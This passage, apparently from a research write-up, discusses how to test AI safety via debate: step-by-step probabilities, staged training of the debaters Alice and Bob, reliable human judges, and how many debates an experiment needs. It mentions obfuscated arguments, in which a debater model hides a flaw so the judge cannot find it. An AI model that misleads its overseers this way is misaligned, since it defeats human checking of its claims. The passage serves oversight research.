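Their remaining recommendation, explicit probabilities, doesn't require a full decomposition. After Alice writes an argument, an experimenter can have both models read it step by step and record the probability each model assigns to each step being true. Steps where the models disagree are natural places to continue the debate. If both models are confident in every step but doubt the conclusion, the argument may be obfuscated.

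Guan and Hou propose building up to the full game in stages. An experimenter would first make sure that the judge gives consistent answers, using claims that a program can check, and then collect coherent decompositions from an untrained Alice. Bob would learn to estimate the probabilities of those subclaims before Alice started learning. The next stage would restrict Alice to fixed kinds of claim, such as "this quotation supports that answer", to see whether the added structure helps. Both sides would then train together, and tests with deep trees and hidden flaws would come last. This order would help settle the dispute over their result, because if joint training still failed when Bob gave good probabilities and the judge was reliable, their explanation in terms of incentives and optimization would be much stronger.

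Barnes wants experiments in which well-trained human judges engage deeply with each debate, and would test whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability, as in the human trials of 2019. Many later studies tested whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed about the high standard and thought the later experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments at all.

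The number of debates an experiment needs depends heavily on the standard it tests. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time without debate. Detecting an improvement to 79%, at two standard errors, takes nearly 900 debates and as many trials without debate. If the aim is instead 95% reliability, 20 debates are informative. Judges who are right 75% of the time would get at least 19 of the 20 right only about 2% of the time, while judges who are right 95% of the time would do so about 74% of the time.

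Human trials may also produce different results from trials with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference in its title, so experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people. Twenty careful debates could not measure a reward as small as the honest minimum, but they could show whether experts who know the right answer can find a stable argument for it and whether other experts can find the flaw in a false argument.
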